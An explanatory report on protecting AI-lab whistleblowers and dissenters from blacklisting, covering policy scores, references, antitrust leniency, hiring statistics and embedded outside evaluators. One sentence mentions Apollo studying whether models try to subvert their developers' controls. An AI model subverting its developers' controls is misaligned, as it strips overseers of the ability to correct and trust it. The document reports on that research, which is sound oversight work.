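A company's whistleblowing policy explains where staff can report a problem and how the company will treat them if they do. In a comparison of six companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, only OpenAI had made its full policy public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not, and none of the six published what became of the reports it received. The comparison may be out of date for Anthropic, which was preparing to publish its policy, according to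 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies, with up to 10 points for each criterion.

| Company | Overall average | Who the policy covers | How easily people can read it | Information about reporting outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
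| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Some of Anthropic's marks are hard for outsiders to check because it described its policy in a company survey without publishing it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes.

The coverage criterion includes prospective employees, but it may not help Joan Pike, because a company usually writes its whistleblowing policy for reports about its own conduct. Lab B could protect applicants who report Lab B and still reject Joan for reporting Lab A.

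A policy might help a recruiter who learns of a secret agreement, if the report goes to the right people. Google's directors discussed the company's agreement with Apple at board meetings, so a recruiter who alerted the board would have been telling people who already knew. A recruiter in that position would need to report to someone outside the company.

### References, reasons and training

An employer that gives a neutral reference confirms only someone's job title and dates of employment. If Lab A did this for everyone who left, Lab B could not learn from a reference that Joan had complained. Lab A would have to treat all its leavers alike, because giving only Joan a neutral reference would hint at a problem. The drawbacks are that good workers would lose a recommendation and a reference wouldn't warn Lab B about an applicant who really did steal files. The rule also wouldn't stop Lab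 A's chief executive from calling Lab B privately about Joan.

If Lab A released Joan from a non-disparagement agreement, she could tell Lab B why she left. Her account might persuade a manager who had read only one side of the story, so the release offers some protection against parallel refusal. It would not help if Lab B had already promised not to hire her.

Labs could also give rejected finalists a written reason. Most reasons would be bland, including those from a manager hiding a phone call, but a false one can become evidence. If Lab B tells Joan in March that it has filled the job and is still advertising it in June, her lawyer can ask why. An internal record of who rejected her and when would be more useful, especially if someone had overruled the interviewers.

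Antitrust training would probably not have changed Eric Schmidt's behaviour, because he already worried that a paper trail could lead to a lawsuit. Training recruiters might help more. Google relied on hundreds of them to follow its do-not-call list, and any who recognised the legal problem could have reported it. But excluding Joan would involve only one or two recruiters, who might be told only that the lab had chosen someone else.

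### Lawyers, money and anonymous reports

Paying for lawyers is one of the few measures that have helped expose secret promises between chief executives, as it did in the Silicon Valley lawsuit. But a few rejections normally won't get Joan's lawyer access to Lab B's emails, so Joan needs a witness first.

An anonymous reporting channel could help expose blacklisting. Someone at Lab B who overheard the call, or received an unexplained instruction to drop Joan, could contact a lawyer or nonprofit without giving their name. Anonymity would offer little protection if only three people knew about the call, because Lab B could guess who had reported it.

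A nonprofit could also hold reports in confidence and look for matches. If three researchers, in different years, each reported that Lab B lost interest the day after it heard from Lab A, none would have much of a case alone, but together they might persuade a court to let their lawyers see the labs' emails. The same comparison could reveal that all three had been in the news, which would point towards parallel refusal.

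Financial support can pay the rent while someone looks for work, but a charity is unlikely to replace a $1 million salary. Financial support also can't extend the deadline for a researcher who must find a new sponsor to keep their visa.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could in principle hear complaints from staff, but the companies' terms differ a lot.

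Anthropic has given six evaluators from METR employee-like access, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in set categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

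An Anthropic employee could therefore tell METR that a manager had threatened a colleague's career. METR assesses the company's practices as well as its models, so it might consider the threat relevant to safety. But METR's task is to assess risks from AI, and it would probably learn about a hiring decision only if someone reported it.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason would not justify removing evidence of a blacklist as easily.

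OpenAI's terms are stricter. It chose four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages.

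Under terms like Apollo's, Joan would take a risk by approaching an evaluator at Lab A. If she had no prior approval, the evaluator would have to bring in Lab A before she could explain her complaint, so Lab A would learn who was complaining.

Publishing the complaint would be difficult too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

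The assessments also concern models rather than personnel. Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving assessors access to staff and clear ways to escalate concerns. It proposes starting with the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment.

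Labs could make these arrangements more useful to dissenters by letting any employee contact evaluators in confidence and letting evaluators review dismissals and do-not-rehire lists. An evaluator with that access might have found Google's do-not-call list, but not an agreement that two executives made by phone and told no one else about.

### Rewarding the first company to confess

The executives always know about such an agreement, and a leniency programme gives them a reason to reveal it by protecting the first company that confesses. Under the U.S. Justice Department's programme for criminal antitrust offences, the first company to qualify avoids prosecution. If it also helps the workers who sue, it can owe them only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Britain has a similar programme, which spared Sky a fine in the sports broadcasting case.

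Suppose a no-poach agreement saves Lab B $50 million a year, and discovery would cost it $200 million. With a 5% chance of discovery this year, the expected penalty is $10 million, so Lab B keeps quiet. Now a senior executive at Lab A falls out with the company, and Lab B thinks there is a 30% chance that Lab A will confess. The expected penalty rises to $60 million, and Lab B does better by confessing first.

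Leniency works only if companies fear the penalty. No American jury has convicted anyone over a no-poach agreement, so Lab B might doubt that prosecutors would win. The Justice Department also denies leniency to clear ringleaders, which might have ruled out Apple but not Adobe.

An agreement about Joan alone is less likely to produce a confession. Perhaps only two people know about it, and prosecutors might not treat excluding one researcher as a crime. If the labs rejected her independently, they have no agreement to confess.

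### Recruiters' records

Investigators could look for do-not-call lists, notes in hiring software and instructions to drop particular applicants. If the agreement was spoken, phone and calendar records could show that Lab B withdrew Joan's offer soon after a call from Lab A, but they would not show what the executives said.

Joan can do a little to expose blacklisting herself. In Britain and California, applicants can request their personal data from many companies. She would learn more from a note that she was "ineligible" or "high risk" than from a rejection email. However, British law exempts confidential references, and a request can't uncover anything that was never written down.

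### Counting moves between labs

A regulator could also look for an agreement by comparing how many people move between two labs with how many it would expect. Suppose 100 researchers leave Lab A for Labs B, C or D over two years, and Lab B accounts for 30% of the researchers those three labs hire from elsewhere. If the researchers from Lab A follow the same pattern, 30 of them should go to Lab B.

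| Destination | Expected hires from Lab A | Observed hires from Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B | 30 | 6 |
| Lab C | 50 | 66 |
| Lab D | 20 | 28 |

If each researcher independently had a 30% chance of going to Lab B, six or fewer would go there less than once in 100 million trials. Chance is a very poor explanation, but there could be reasons other than an agreement. Lab B might be in another country, do different research or have a bad reputation among Lab A's staff. The regulator could check whether few people moved from Lab B to Lab A too, and whether the numbers fell suddenly after the two chief executives met. A sudden fall in both directions would justify asking for the executives' emails.

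The method needs a lot of data. Keenable's count of publicly reported moves averages only about one per route, so even if every route were equally popular, more than a third would probably have no moves by chance. A regulator would need the labs' own hiring records.

No amount of data about total moves would show what happened to Joan. If Lab B rejected her because of a phone call, it might hire 29 people from Lab A instead of 30, but in this example chance alone typically changes the total by four or five.

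A regulator has a better chance of detecting blacklisting by checking dissenters as a group than by checking individual cases. Suppose 40 known critics apply to labs that make offers to half of similar applicants, and only ten critics get one. If the outcomes were independent, a result that low would happen by chance about once in 900 trials. It would be good evidence that speaking out had hurt the critics, but not that the labs had agreed to reject them rather than deciding separately. The regulator would also need to know who had applied and was good enough to hire, and the labs hold most of this information.

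### Jobs outside the labs

Outside employers make exclusion less harmful and give a dismissed researcher somewhere to work while pursuing a complaint, though they can't reveal a secret agreement. Policy and forecasting nonprofits are the hardest for a lab to influence, because they can do much of their work without its models. Daniel Kokotajlo and Devin Kim both moved to nonprofits. Joan could keep arguing for better testing from a nonprofit, but she would lose access to the unreleased models she previously tested.

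An independent evaluator could offer work closer to her old job, and some evaluators are well protected from financial pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology news article *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). METR's funders include individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

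Access is a bigger weakness than money. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. But if Lab A had fired Joan for supposedly mishandling sensitive information, the same checks would let it keep her out. An evaluator could give her other work or avoid the problem by hiring someone else. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used this power against a critic.

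Joan's shares could also be an obstacle. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, so a former employee who couldn't or didn't want to sell might have to evaluate other labs' models.

Evaluators can also have commercial ties to the labs. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. If a lab bought an evaluator that had hired one of the lab's critics, the critic would be working for the lab again.

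Government institutes don't depend on the labs for funding, but they too need the labs' cooperation for much of their testing of unreleased models. The institutes may also require security vetting, which could be harder to pass after an accusation of leaking, even a false one.

Evaluators sometimes criticise the labs they depend on for access. In early December 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo's public criticism makes it more plausible that an evaluator would hire someone a lab disliked.
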